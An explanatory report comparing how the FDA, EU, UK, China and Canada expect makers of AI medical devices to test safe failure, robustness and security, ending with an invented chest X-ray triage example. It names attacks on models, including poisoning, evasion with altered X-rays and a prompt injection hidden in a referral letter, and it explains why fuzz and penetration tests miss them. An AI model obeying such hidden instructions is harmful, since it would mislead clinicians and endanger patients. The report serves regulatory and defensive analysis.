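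The FDA recommends that test data generally come from clinical sites that did not contribute to development, and that the developers have no access to the data. It suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites "may be appropriate". It also recommends that manufacturers write the study protocol and statistical plan in advance, and that nobody adjust the model in response to the test results. These recommendations would exclude a cut-off chosen and tested on the same children, like Agarwal and colleagues' cut-off for Lunit INSIGHT.

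Testing at new hospitals covers only one kind of unfamiliar input. The skin models that Bungert and colleagues tested performed far better at new hospitals than on new types of lesion. A manufacturer could follow the three-site advice exactly without learning how its device handles a disease it was never trained to recognise.

Manufacturers should also report results separately by patients' age, sex, race and ethnicity, and by disease, site and equipment, such as the brand of camera. A group needs enough patients for a statistical test only if the manufacturer makes a performance claim about it. For other groups, the FDA asks for "reasonable numbers", so the results may be too imprecise to reveal a weakness in a small group.

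### Input checks that discard difficult cases

The draft's recommendations on input checks come closest to measuring safe failure. The FDA asks manufacturers to describe any quality-control algorithm, including one from another company, and explain how its criteria suit the intended patients and setting. It warns that such an algorithm may discard images that are difficult but good enough to use, which makes the remaining results look better. In its example, two phone apps use the same model to detect a skin disease, but app A appears more accurate than app B because it rejects more images.

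The recommended remedy is to report the share of rejected images and recalculate the results as if the model had failed on every rejected image. The example below does this with invented counts for 200 patients with the disease. Without an input check, the model would recognise the disease in 160 of them.

| | App A | App B |
|---|---|---|
| Disease found | 144 | 154 |
| Disease missed | 16 | 36 |
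| Rejected, would have been found | 16 | 6 |
| Rejected, would have been missed | 24 | 4 |
| Sensitivity, rejected images left out | 144/160 = 90.0% | 154/190 = 81.1% |
| Sensitivity, rejected images counted as failures | 144/200 = 72.0% | 154/200 = 77.0% |
| Silent failures among all 200 patients | 16/200 = 8.0% | 36/200 = 18.0% |

App A looks better when the rejected images are left out and worse when they count as failures. Leaving them out favors A unfairly, but the worst-case figure counts a rejected photograph as a missed disease, so A gets no credit for withholding 24 answers that would have been wrong. If the rejected patients reach a dermatologist in time, A is probably the safer app. The draft does not specifically recommend reporting silent failures, but a manufacturer that has done the recommended analysis already has the data to count them.

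### Labels and monitoring after sale

The FDA asks that labels describe all known limitations, even those too minor for a formal warning. In its example, the training data included only a few patients with a rare form of a disease, which would be useful to know when the model suggests that diagnosis. Labels should also list compatible input devices and explain what happens if an input is lost.

A label works only if users read it and apply it to each patient. Lunit INSIGHT, for example, scored children's X-rays even though its maker intended it for adults. In an appendix, the FDA accepts that telling users about a significant clinical risk may not adequately control that risk.

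The draft also says that tests before sale may not completely control risks, because patients, equipment and clinical practice change. It describes a monitoring plan that covers shifts in input data, missing values, mismatched data types, and changes in users' behaviour. Such monitoring could detect when a laboratory changes its units.

Whether a manufacturer has to submit a plan depends on its route to market:

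| Route | Monitoring plan |
|---|---|
| 510(k) | Generally not required, unless it is a special control for that type of device or particular circumstances call for it |
| De Novo | The FDA may make it a special control for the new type of device |
| Premarket approval | The FDA may make it a condition of approval |

Most AI devices reach the market through a 510(k), the route with the weakest expectation. Manufacturers on every route must still report the deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions they learn of. But a silent failure leads to a report only if somebody notices it, and a patient whose cancer the software missed may not get the correct diagnosis until a year later at another hospital.

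The FDA is still looking for good ways to monitor AI-enabled medical devices. In September 2025, it asked the public to share practical experience of measuring their performance in real use, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input On Real-World Performance Of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025).

### Security threats and the minimum tests

The FDA lists seven ways in which a cyberattack could affect an AI model:

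| Threat | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Plants false or altered data, which may lead to wrong diagnoses |
| Model inversion or stealing | Uses forged data to infer details of the model or copy it |
| Model evasion | Alters an input so that the model misclassifies it |
| Data leakage | Gains access to sensitive data from training or use |
| Overfitting | Makes the model fit some data too closely, so that it copes badly with modified patient data |
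| Model bias | Manipulates training data to create a bias, or exploits an existing one |
| Performance drift | Gradually shifts the input data so that accuracy falls |

The altered X-rays and mammograms in earlier sections are examples of model evasion. The list does not mention prompt injection.

Manufacturers should explain how their security tests address these risks, and the tests should include at least fuzz testing and penetration testing. In *fuzz testing*, a program sends the device many malformed inputs, such as half an image file or a heart rate written in letters, and records any crashes or other faults. In *penetration testing*, security specialists try to break in as an attacker would, for example by replacing an X-ray on its way to the software.

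A fuzz test can provide evidence of safe failure if the tester records whether the device withholds its output or returns a normal-looking score for half an image. But an X-ray altered by one brightness level is a well-formed file, and a test for crashes would not detect the resulting misdiagnosis. Penetration testers may show that an intruder could substitute the altered file but not measure how often the model misclassifies it. A device could therefore pass both tests even if the attacks Ma and colleagues used would reduce its accuracy to zero.

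The FDA suggests countering model evasion with adversarial training and strict checks that inputs match expected patterns. It asks manufacturers to explain how they manage any loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs that adversarial training causes. The evidence for both controls is weak. In Pal and colleagues' experiment, retraining recovered little of the lost performance, and input checks may stop crude changes but not an adaptive attack like that of Yao and colleagues.

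The draft also suggests cryptographic hashes, though only as a protection against poisoned data.

Section 524B of the Act, which Congress added in 2022, makes some security work compulsory for *cyber devices*, meaning those with software that can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The manufacturer must submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security, provide updates, and list the software components. Section 524B does not mention machine learning or require any particular test. The FDA offers its AI security recommendations, which include fuzz and penetration testing as a minimum, to help manufacturers meet these duties.

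For general security advice, the draft refers to the FDA's 2023 guidance on premarket cybersecurity, which the agency reissued in June 2025 with a new part on section 524B. The 2023 version's objectives are authenticity (which includes integrity), authorisation, availability, confidentiality, and secure and timely updates. An intruder who changes an X-ray in the hospital's network violates the image's integrity. But a dermatologist who alters a photograph before sending it to an insurer is an authorised user submitting their own file, so the device can meet every objective and still produce a wrong result from the altered photograph. Testing for that attack requires a threat model that includes dishonest users.

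### Tests and pass marks that the draft leaves out

The draft does not recommend building an out-of-distribution test set, testing the device on unseen attacks, or letting an attacker adapt to the defence. It also sets no pass mark for accuracy, coverage or silent failures. Manufacturers choose their own success criteria, justify them clinically, and fix them before the study. In the FDA's invented example of a program that screens for a heart condition called Disease X, the lower ends of the 95% confidence intervals have to be at least 75% for sensitivity and at least 50% for the share of positive results that are correct.

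It makes sense to leave numbers out of a document that covers every kind of AI device, because a silent-failure rate that might be acceptable in software that sorts routine X-rays could be disastrous in a robot guiding a needle near the retina. Manufacturers can ask the FDA for feedback on a test plan before testing begins, as the maker of IDx-DR did when it discussed a sensitivity goal.

The drawback is that two manufacturers with similar devices may test very different things, and a manufacturer that never looks for failures on unusual inputs has fewer limitations to put on its label. A general recommendation to hold out at least one kind of input and one kind of attack would not require a common pass mark, so each manufacturer could still argue that its results are good enough for the device's intended use.

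A manufacturer that wants to run stricter tests can cite the draft, which quotes the FDA's 1996 statement that manufacturers are expected to identify hazards "in both normal and fault conditions". Damaged, unsuitable or deliberately altered inputs fit naturally under fault conditions.

### What the public summary shows

The FDA publishes a summary of the evidence for most authorised devices. For AI, the draft recommends that the summary describe the type of model and its limitations, the training and test data, the statistical confidence of the predictions, and any plans for updates. The draft does not list robustness or security results among these items.

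The FDA's example shows that a summary can lack any cases in which a program displays an error message. The Disease X program reads electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, and displays an error message if a recording fails its quality checks. All 25,000 patients in the analysis received either a positive result (7,600) or a negative one (17,400), so none received an error message. The study had excluded ECGs with missing or corrupt signals, recordings of the wrong length, recordings from other machines, and patients with pacemakers.

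A hospital could not estimate from this summary how often the software would withhold a result, or how it would handle a patient with a pacemaker who wasn't screened out. The comparison with the predicate device lists an error message as an output of the new device only, but describes the two devices' outputs as "similar". The summary's one sentence on security says that the manufacturer carried out and documented testing as the FDA's guidance recommends. The example only illustrates the format, so real summaries may give more detail.

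### The discussion paper on generative AI

*Generative AI*, which includes the language models in the previous section, produces new content such as text or images. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on how to regulate medical devices that use it. The agency states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not set expectations for evidence in future applications. The FDA is accepting comments until October 19, 2026.

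Testing a sample of inputs provides less assurance for generative devices than for an eye camera, whose future photographs will probably resemble past ones. MedTech Dive points out that generative devices may accept open-ended inputs, perform several tasks and produce variable outputs. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), an earlier summary for an advisory meeting, describes a chatbot that suggests diagnoses from laboratory results, vital signs and free text. A patient may have a combination of these that the developers never encountered.

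The 2024 summary also notes that training datasets are often too large for developers to know everything in them. This makes it hard to test fairly on unseen cases, because the tester cannot confirm that a published medical case was absent from the training data. Newly written cases avoid this problem as long as they remain unpublished.

The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI-enabled medical devices would grade risk by what the software does, from giving information to acting without supervision, and by the consequence of relying on a wrong output (Lenz, *Regulating a Moving Target*, 2026). The FDA does not specify how much evidence each level of risk would require, or how the levels relate to the existing device classes (Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

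For tests before sale, the agency is considering an approach modelled on the way doctors train, obtain a licence and practise under supervision. It has two parts:

1. *Benchmarking* uses standard, reusable tests to measure clinical knowledge, analysis, safe behaviour and performance across different settings.
2. *Clinical confirmation* examines the device with real or realistic cases. The options include past patients' data, actors who play patients, review by clinicians, and *shadow deployment*, in which the software runs in a clinic but does not influence care.

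The comparison with doctors is limited because a language model that answers a question correctly may get it wrong when a patient words it differently, as Gabriel and Yusuf's cases in Nigerian Pidgin showed. An examiner can assume that a doctor would answer both versions correctly. Benchmarks for language models therefore need several wordings of each case and repeated runs.

Reusing a benchmark also makes it less useful as a test of unseen inputs, because developers can tune their models to it. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA asks whether independent organisations could maintain the test data and carry out part of the assessment. This might help, because they could keep some cases secret and replace them regularly.

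### Accepting more uncertainty before sale

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty when authorising a generative device if the manufacturer monitors the device closely afterwards. Arnold & Porter mention repeating the benchmarks regularly and having clinicians review sampled outputs. The argument for this approach is that some failures will appear only in use, because nobody can list every input in advance, but the approach also exposes patients to undiscovered failures.

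Reviewing a sample is a slow way to find rare errors. Suppose a device produces 10,000 outputs a month, one in 1,000 is a dangerous silent failure, and clinicians check 100 outputs chosen at random. They have about a 10% chance of seeing at least one dangerous failure in the first month and a 70% chance within a year, when the device will have produced about 120 of them. A targeted attack on a few patients would be even harder to find this way. Monitoring is more useful for common faults and gradual changes, so it cannot replace a search for dangerous failures before the device is sold.

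Lenz doubts the FDA would readily accept the exchange. Earlier guidance allowed evidence gathered after sale to resolve some remaining questions, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to use that option. She also thinks the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers.

Many generative devices will depend on a model from another company, which can change it without involving the device manufacturer. Covington reports that the FDA would hold the manufacturer responsible for evaluating the finished device. The agency asks how contracts and technical controls could help manufacturers detect and respond to a supplier's updates. It also suggests that model suppliers could voluntarily file information with the FDA, which manufacturers could cite with permission. Such a file could save repeated work, but it would not show how the model behaves with a particular hospital's letters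 and instructions. The FDA proposes no separate rules for agents that use tools or carry out several steps, but it asks whether they need additional tests.

Early reactions differ on how urgent the questions are. Lenz considers benchmarking and clinical confirmation essentially new names for established kinds of testing. She argues that the paper skips the more basic problem of how a manufacturer should define acceptable performance for a device whose answers vary. In MedTech Dive, the chief executive of Aidoc describes guidance on generative AI as helpful but not critical, while the head of UpDoc, which uses AI agents to follow up with patients between visits, wants the FDA to take the lead. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, says that because "no one really wants to be the guinea pig," some developers are waiting for the FDA to clarify what it will require.

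## What the European Union, the United Kingdom, China and Canada ask for

The European Union (EU) addresses model evasion in law, whereas the FDA names it only in a nonbinding draft. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to take measures, where appropriate, against inputs designed to cause a mistake. Medical devices do not have to meet this requirement until August 2, 2028. Until then, a manufacturer's evidence has to satisfy the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which has applied since May 2021 and does not explicitly address risks specific to AI.

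### Two laws for one product

Most AI devices will eventually have to meet both laws. *MDCG 2025-6*, a non-binding guidance document, explains how. It comes from the EU's committee of national device regulators (MDCG, 2025), and the EU's AI Board also endorsed it. A device is *high-risk* under the AI Act if its AI is a medical device or a safety component of one, and if the MDR requires a *notified body* to assess the device. Notified bodies are assessors, mostly private companies, that member states designate to check products before sale.

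The MDR sorts devices into classes from I (lowest risk) to III. Devices in classes IIa, IIb and III need a notified body, and MDCG expects most AI devices to fall into one of these classes. The high-risk duties do not apply to most Class I devices, because their makers check their own compliance. They also do not apply to software that a hospital develops and uses only in-house under the MDR's exemption. A hospital that builds its own sepsis model could therefore have no duty under Article 15, although its patients face the same risk of silent failure. MDCG plans further guidance on in-house devices.

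The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 and narrowed the meaning of "safety component". According to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026), a component now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. An AI image-quality check for a conventional eye camera would probably qualify if its provider sells it to prevent missed disease, but might not if the provider sells it to save the operator time.

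Manufacturers can keep one technical file for both laws and build the AI Act's tests into those they already run for the MDR.

### What Article 15 requires

The European Commission's *Article 15* deals with faults and attacks in separate paragraphs. Paragraph 4 requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its surroundings. Manufacturers must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this. They may use redundancy, which can include backup or fail-safe plans, but the paragraph does not require such plans.

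Sáez and colleagues describe an emergency call that shows how hard this paragraph is to apply. A professor reports that a 20-year-old student is struggling to breathe. An AI triage system classifies her condition as not life-threatening, so the dispatch centre sends a basic ambulance, and she dies of a blood clot in the lung on the way. She had recently started taking oral contraceptives, which raise the risk of clots, but the system did not have this information. The software was not broken, and it is debatable whether a missing fact counts as an "inconsistency".

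Sáez and colleagues read paragraph 4 as letting designers choose the method, which could be as simple as making the system stop or warn the user. Either response would have helped the student only if the dispatcher had then acted on it.

Stopping a device can itself be dangerous. MDCG notes that software in a highly autonomous surgical device should not let a person intervene during critical parts of an operation if the intervention would leave the patient at risk. For the needle near the retina, a fail-safe plan might have to specify a controlled withdrawal, because switching off the robot could leave the needle inside the eye.

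Rare diseases and new scanners are not obviously errors or faults either. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats distribution shift as part of non-adversarial robustness, separate from robustness to attacks. If courts and assessors follow that division, paragraph 4 would cover an unfamiliar scanner and paragraph 5 a deliberately altered X-ray.

Paragraph 5 requires systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, this must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including poisoned training data and adversarial examples. The phrase "unauthorised third parties" clearly covers an intruder in a hospital network, but it may not cover the dishonest dermatologist, whom the insurer allows to send photographs. The list of attacks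 does not depend on who carries them out, so a cautious manufacturer would test for attacks by both.

The list does not name prompt injection, but an instruction hidden in a referral letter fits the Act's description of an adversarial example because it is an input designed to cause a mistake.

Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy, no size of attack that a system must withstand and no test method. It requires the Commission to encourage others to develop benchmarks and ways of measuring robustness. MDCG explains that another part of the Act requires manufacturers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they have defined beforehand. As under the FDA's draft, makers of similar devices could choose very different thresholds, and the assessor would have to judge whether the risk management file justifies them.

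Manufacturers must declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, and Article 13 requires them to include the level of robustness and cybersecurity they tested. A hospital cannot interpret that level unless it knows which attack the manufacturer used. Mercolli and colleagues therefore want the threat model to be part of the device's official scope. They also want hospitals to see the risk evaluation behind the certificate, and argue that a hospital without this information has to assume the worst.

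### Which duties apply now

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| The MDR's rules on safety, clinical evidence and monitoring | May 2021 |
| Telling people that they are interacting with an AI system | August 2, 2026 |
| High-risk duties for stand-alone systems on the AI Act's own list | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk duties for medical devices that need a notified body | August 2, 2028 |

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the AI Act, entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review, and postponed the Act's date for medical devices by a year, to August 2, 2028. MDCG's guidance still gives the old date of August 2, 2027.

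When the AI Act's duties begin for emergency triage software depends on how the software is classified. Sáez and colleagues place their dispatch system on the Act's own list, for which the duties begin in December 2027. MDCG says triage software that qualifies as a medical device should follow the device route, which would give its manufacturer until August 2028 if the software needs a notified body.

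Copies of a device already in use may stay outside the high-risk duties for longer. Under the old timetable, MDCG explained that a device placed on the market before the deadline would come under these duties only if its design later changed significantly. It added that "placing on the market" refers to each individual product, not to a model or type. If the same reading holds for the new date, a hospital could keep using an unchanged X-ray program bought in 2027 without its manufacturer having to meet Article 15, but a copy sold in September 2028 would have to comply.

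### The dispute over regulating devices twice

The amendment nearly removed medical devices from the AI Act's direct control. Caroli (2026), in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, reports that the European Parliament wanted to exempt all the regulated products in dispute, including machinery, toys and medical devices. It argued that these sectors already had strict rules and that a second set would duplicate work and add costs. A group of member states led by Germany had pressed for a similar change, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026).

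The exemption covers only machinery. Medical devices remain under the AI Act, but certain requirements will not apply where the MDR already protects health, safety and fundamental rights equally well or better. This must not lower the overall level of protection. *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* reports that the Commission must set out the details in delegated acts by August 2, 2027. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026), which relied on press releases about the provisional deal, called them implementing acts.

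The complaint about duplication seems fair for much of the paperwork. Both laws require risk management, technical documentation, a quality management system and monitoring after sale, and the notified bodies see considerable overlap. The complaint is much weaker for deliberate attacks on a model. The MDR requires information security in general terms, and a manufacturer could argue that this includes adversarial examples. But a device can satisfy such terms, like the FDA's general security objectives, and still misread an altered X-ray. If the Commission treated the MDR's general wording as equivalent to Article 15, it would remove the only explicit duty to consider such inputs.

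In December 2025, in a separate proposal to revise the MDR, the Commission proposed moving medical devices to the part of the AI Act that works through each sector's own law. The high-risk requirements would no longer apply to devices directly, and the Commission could write AI-specific requirements into device law instead. Unless Parliament and the Council adopt such a change, August 2, 2028 remains the date for manufacturers to plan around.

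### How notified bodies check the evidence

A notified body audits the manufacturer's quality management system, reviews technical documentation and carries out inspections. When the high-risk duties begin, it will have to consider Article 15 in the same assessment, so a device will not need a second certificate from another organisation.

A notified body may issue a certificate without reading every device's file. MDCG confirms that the MDR's sampling rules will continue to apply. For Class IIa, the notified body must examine at least one representative device in each category, and for Class IIb, at least one in each narrower group. If a manufacturer has five Class IIa programs in the same category, each for detecting a different disease on X-rays, the notified body could examine one program's tests on unusual images and certify all five without reading the other four files. A hospital that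 buys one of those four should ask the manufacturer for the test results, because the certificate alone does not show that an outsider has checked them.

Team-NB and IG-NB, the European and German associations of notified bodies, state in *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices* (2024) that their members do not currently consider devices that continue to learn after sale certifiable. They make an exception if the manufacturer takes measures to keep the device operating safely within the limits it has validated. This restriction protects the value of a test on unseen inputs, because a model that changes after the test may no longer behave as it did then.

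### The documents and questions to expect

The associations' questionnaire is the most detailed public guide to what European assessors want to see. It is not compulsory and does not yet take account of the AI Act. The associations adopted it in November 2024, and Team-NB (2025) still listed version 1.1, dated December 2024, as active in April 2025. The table groups the questionnaire's questions about safe failure by the document where an assessor would expect to find the answer.

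| Document | Questions about safe failure |
|---|---|
| Risk management file | What could happen if inputs have the wrong format, if patients or users differ from those specified, or if the system is unavailable? |
| Software requirements | How does the system behave when an input does not meet its requirements, and how does it detect its own failures? |
| User interface specification | What does the screen show when an input is invalid or unexpected? |
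| Data records | How does the manufacturer handle missing values, outliers and different units, and keep test data out of training? |
| Model evaluation report | On which cases does the model do particularly badly, and where are the limits of safe operation? |
| Security risk assessment | Which attacks apply, including poisoning, evasion and theft of the model, and what reduces the risk? |
| Usability report | Do users check the results or trust them blindly? |
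| Instructions for use | For which patients and data must nobody use the device, and what can reduce its accuracy? |
| Clinical evaluation | Do the results support the expected benefit, and do they apply to different groups of patients? |
| Monitoring plan | Do inputs in daily use still resemble the training data, and at what threshold will the manufacturer act? |

These questions cover how a manufacturer handles an unsuitable input, from the first risk analysis to the message on the screen. For example, the manufacturer of a chest X-ray program for adults would have to analyse what happens when a hospital submits a child's image, specify how the program should respond and decide what the doctor sees. The usability question also reflects the finding that clinicians often accept a wrong result.

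Assessors using the questionnaire ask whether the manufacturer has taken measures to harden its algorithms against adversarial attacks, but not how well those measures work or whether the manufacturer tested them on unseen attacks. A manufacturer could answer yes after retraining its model on altered X-rays, even if the retraining helped as little as it did in Pal and colleagues' experiment.

Most of the questions cite a section of the MDR or a technical standard, but the one about the limits of safe operation, which suggests worst-case analysis and tests beyond the specified range, cites neither. A manufacturer could decline to run these tests because the assessor has named no rule that requires them. The assessor could reply that the MDR still obliges the manufacturer to identify and reduce foreseeable hazards, but they would have to agree on how much testing is enough.

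Manufacturers also need a list of attacks to start from. The notified bodies suggest public sources such as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a catalogue of attacks on machine learning, and MAUDE, the FDA's database of device incidents. AAMI CR515, an American document from 2025, describes 15 types of threat to devices that use machine learning, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*. They include attacks that change a model's output after the model produces it. Robustness tests on altered X-rays would miss such an attack because the model's own answer is correct.

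After August 2028, hospitals will produce some of the evidence too. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and requires the organisations using them to monitor how they work and inform the manufacturer where relevant. If the log includes withheld outputs, a hospital could calculate coverage for each month and each scanner. To calculate the silent-failure rate, somebody would also have to establish the correct diagnoses.

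### Unfinished standards and a method available now

A *harmonised standard* is a European technical standard that the EU has recognised for a particular law. A product that follows one is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Harmonised standards for Article 15 would probably turn "as resilient as possible" into tests and records that an assessor can check. The European standards organisations are working on standards for robustness and cybersecurity, but *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* reported in May 2026 that the full set for high-risk systems was not expected until late 2026. The lack of these standards was one of the main reasons for postponing the duties.

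In the meantime, manufacturers can use the international ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks. The first part, a technical report from 2021, gives an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods. Statistical methods measure performance on a sample of inputs, and empirical methods rely on trials and expert judgement. The second part, from 2023, explains how to use *formal methods*, which are meant to prove that a model's answer stays the same for every change to the input within a stated limit.

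A simple invented example shows the difference from running attacks. Suppose that a model adds up three vital signs, each expressed as a number of standard deviations from the average, with weights $w$ of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. It raises an alert at a total of 1.0. If each measurement may be wrong by up to $\varepsilon=0.2$, the largest possible change in the total is

$$\varepsilon\sum_j |w_j| = 0.2\times(0.8+0.6+0.4)=0.36$$

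No combination of permitted errors can lower a patient's total from 1.50 to below 1.14, so the alert will remain. This calculation proves that the errors cannot remove the alert, which failed attacks cannot prove, however many are tried. A total of 1.30 could fall to 0.94, and the patient would lose the alert. A tester could report the share of patients with alerts for whom such a proof exists.

The calculation is exact here because the model only adds. In a neural network, the software has to track the possible range of values through many layers. Fast methods tend to overestimate that range, so they may fail to prove that a stable answer is stable. Exact methods can take too long on large models.

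A proof also covers only the changes the tester has specified, so a proof about small pixel changes gives no assurance about redrawn images or new diseases. It does not show that the original diagnosis was right either.

ISO/IEC 24029 sets no pass mark for clinical devices, and following it does not by itself create a legal presumption of conformity under the AI Act. The notified bodies' questions cite other international standards on subjects such as bias and data quality, but not this one. A manufacturer that uses the standard should therefore explain to the assessor why its chosen limits are clinically realistic.

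### Trials in the United Kingdom

British device law has no counterpart to Article 15. The Medical Devices Regulations 2002 are based on older EU directives and contain no specific test for AI. Great Britain also accepts many devices that carry the EU's CE mark, so a notified body may already have assessed a product that a British hospital buys. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had stricter duties to monitor their devices in Great Britain after sale.

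The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) started the AI Airlock in 2024 to learn where existing rules work badly for AI. It is a *regulatory sandbox*, a supervised trial in which the regulator, manufacturers and health-service staff examine a regulatory problem using real products. The first round included software built on language models and a service from the company Newton's Tree that monitors other AI products in hospitals. The problems it explored included detecting failures after sale and made-up text generated by language models.

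The Airlock's results are most useful as advice on methods. The first round involved only a handful of products, too few to estimate how often clinical AI fails silently or how many failures a monitoring service would catch. Taking part does not earn a product regulatory approval, and the trials do not set a pass mark for other manufacturers.

### Review guidelines in China and Canada

China's National Medical Products Administration must register moderate- and high-risk devices, including most diagnostic AI, before they can be sold. Its review centre published an advisory guideline for AI devices in March 2022. Applicants may use other methods if they can show that these satisfy the regulations.

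The guideline treats robustness as part of evaluating an algorithm's performance. It also appears to name a stress test, which uses rare or unusual real cases, and an adversarial test, which uses deliberately altered ones. If so, it is more specific than Article 15, which names the attack but doesn't specify a test. Manufacturers should confirm in the Chinese original when each test applies and what would justify leaving it out. An applicant could still make the adversarial test easy to pass by choosing a weak attack.

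Health Canada published its guidance on machine learning-enabled devices in February 2025. It covers classes II to IV, the classes that need a licence. The guidance is not legally binding, but Canada's Medical Devices Regulations are, and they require manufacturers to validate their software's performance.

Canada's guidance approaches robustness mainly through risk management. Manufacturers should consider hazards such as wrong outputs, bias, declining performance and users who rely too much on the software. They should also describe the intended patients and the equipment that supplies the inputs. The manufacturer would therefore have to explain how it controls the risk from foreseeable inputs outside the intended use. The guidance does not appear to require a separate test on unseen attacks, so a Canadian application could be complete without one.

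### The five jurisdictions compared

A manufacturer that sells in several countries can meet most of these expectations with one set of tests, because no authority sets a pass mark that conflicts with another's. It would still have to present the results differently to each authority. The US row covers the FDA's draft guidance as well as binding law.

| Jurisdiction | Binding force | Unusual inputs | Deliberate attacks | Monitoring after sale | Numerical threshold |
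|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | MDR binding now; Article 15 binding on devices from August 2, 2028; questionnaire advisory | Errors, faults and inconsistencies in law; unspecified inputs and patients in the questionnaire | Adversarial examples named in law, with no set test | Compulsory | None; the manufacturer sets its own in advance |
| United Kingdom | Device law binding; AI Airlock exploratory | General safety duties, with no AI-specific test | No AI-specific test in device law | Compulsory, with stricter rules in Great Britain since June 2025 | None for AI |
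| China | Registration compulsory; 2022 guideline advisory | Robustness; stress tests apparently named | Adversarial tests apparently named | Compulsory | None for AI devices in general |
| Canada | Regulations binding; 2025 guidance advisory | Covered mainly through risk management | General cybersecurity guidance; apparently no test on unseen attacks | Incident reports compulsory; monitoring plans advisory | None for AI devices in general |
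| United States | Statute, regulations and special controls binding; AI guidance still a draft | Reasonably foreseeable changes in inputs and use | Model evasion named; fuzz and penetration tests recommended | Incident reports compulsory; a monitoring plan depends on the route to market | None in the draft |

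## A test plan for one device, from hazard to evidence file

LungFirst is an invented program that looks for a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. A lung collapses when air leaks between it and the chest wall, and a severe collapse can kill a patient unless someone releases the air quickly. The radiologists who use LungFirst read X-rays in order of arrival, except that the program moves suspected cases to the front of the queue. The manufacturer intends it for adults' chest X-rays from a list of named scanners. Its test results and pass marks are also invented.

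The program gives every X-ray one of three labels:

- *Priority*: the X-ray moves to the front.
- *Analysed, no priority*: the X-ray keeps its place.
- *Not analysed*: an input check has withheld the output, and the X-ray keeps its place with a notice beside it.

A similar product, Lunit INSIGHT CXR Triage, flags chest X-rays that may show a collapsed lung or fluid around the lung but doesn't change the order of the queue, according to Innolitics. Under the US rule for triage software, printed in the Federal Register (2020), normal care remains the default for every case. The software must not remove cases from the queue, according to FindLaw's copy of the rule.

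### From hazard to harm to control

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. A manufacturer lists each *hazard* (a possible source of harm) and the *hazardous situation* in which it could reach a patient. It then estimates the risk, which combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. If the risk exceeds a limit the manufacturer has set, the manufacturer adds controls and checks that they work. It has to keep checking after the device is sold.

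ISO's *Medical devices* (2026), or ISO/TS 24971-2, supplements the standard with guidance for devices that use machine learning. According to the final draft (ISO, 2026), it adds no new process or requirements. The supplement excludes large language models and other generative AI, so the maker of a program that summarises referral letters would need other guidance. The FDA's 2025 draft predates the supplement and instead recommends an American document, AAMI CR34971. AAMI (2023) describes the guide that grew out of that document, and ISO drew on that guide for the supplement.

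For LungFirst, the main entries in the risk management file might look like this:

| Hazard | Hazardous situation | Harm | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model misses a collapsed lung | The X-ray waits behind others, and a doctor takes the label as reassurance | Treatment comes too late | Input checks; a label that does not say "normal" |
| The software withholds an output | The X-ray leaves the queue | Nobody reads it | LungFirst cannot delete an X-ray or move it back |
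| The model flags too many healthy patients | Other patients wait longer | Late treatment for any urgent disease | An alarm on the share of flagged X-rays |
| The program stops responding | New X-rays never reach the queue | Late treatment for everyone | X-rays enter the queue before LungFirst analyses them |

ISO 14971 ranks safe design first among risk controls, protective measures second, and information for users last. Denying LungFirst permission to remove X-rays is safe design, and its age check is a protective measure. A line in the manual that restricts the program to adults counts only as information for users.

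Programmers alone are unlikely to think of all these hazards. ISO's draft recommends a team that also understands hospital computer systems, software testing, usability and the clinical workflow. A radiographer might know, for example, that portable X-rays from intensive care sometimes arrive without a birth date, which would defeat the age check.

### What a missed case costs in waiting time

A silent failure in a queue delays care, and queueing theory gives a rough estimate of the delay. *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023) models departments that use triage software. In its simplest case, one radiologist reads every image at the same average speed and interrupts other work as soon as a flagged image arrives.

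Let *T* be the average reading time, *ρ* the share of the radiologist's time that all X-rays take up, and *ρ₊* the share that flagged ones take up. Solving the model gives these average waits before reading begins:

$$W_{\text{no software}}=\frac{\rho T}{1-\rho}\qquad W_{\text{flagged}}=\frac{\rho_+T}{1-\rho_+}\qquad W_{\text{not flagged}}=\frac{T}{(1-\rho_+)(1-\rho)}-T$$

Suppose an X-ray takes 4 minutes to read, the radiologist is busy 90% of the time, and 2% of patients have a collapsed lung. LungFirst flags 90% of those patients and 5% of the others, which is 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.7% of all X-rays, so *ρ₊* is 0.9 × 0.067 = 0.06.

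| X-ray | Average wait |
|---|---|
| Any, without LungFirst | 36 minutes |
| Flagged | 15 seconds |
| Not flagged | 39 minutes |
| Not flagged, after a new scanner raises the flagged share to 30% | 51 minutes |

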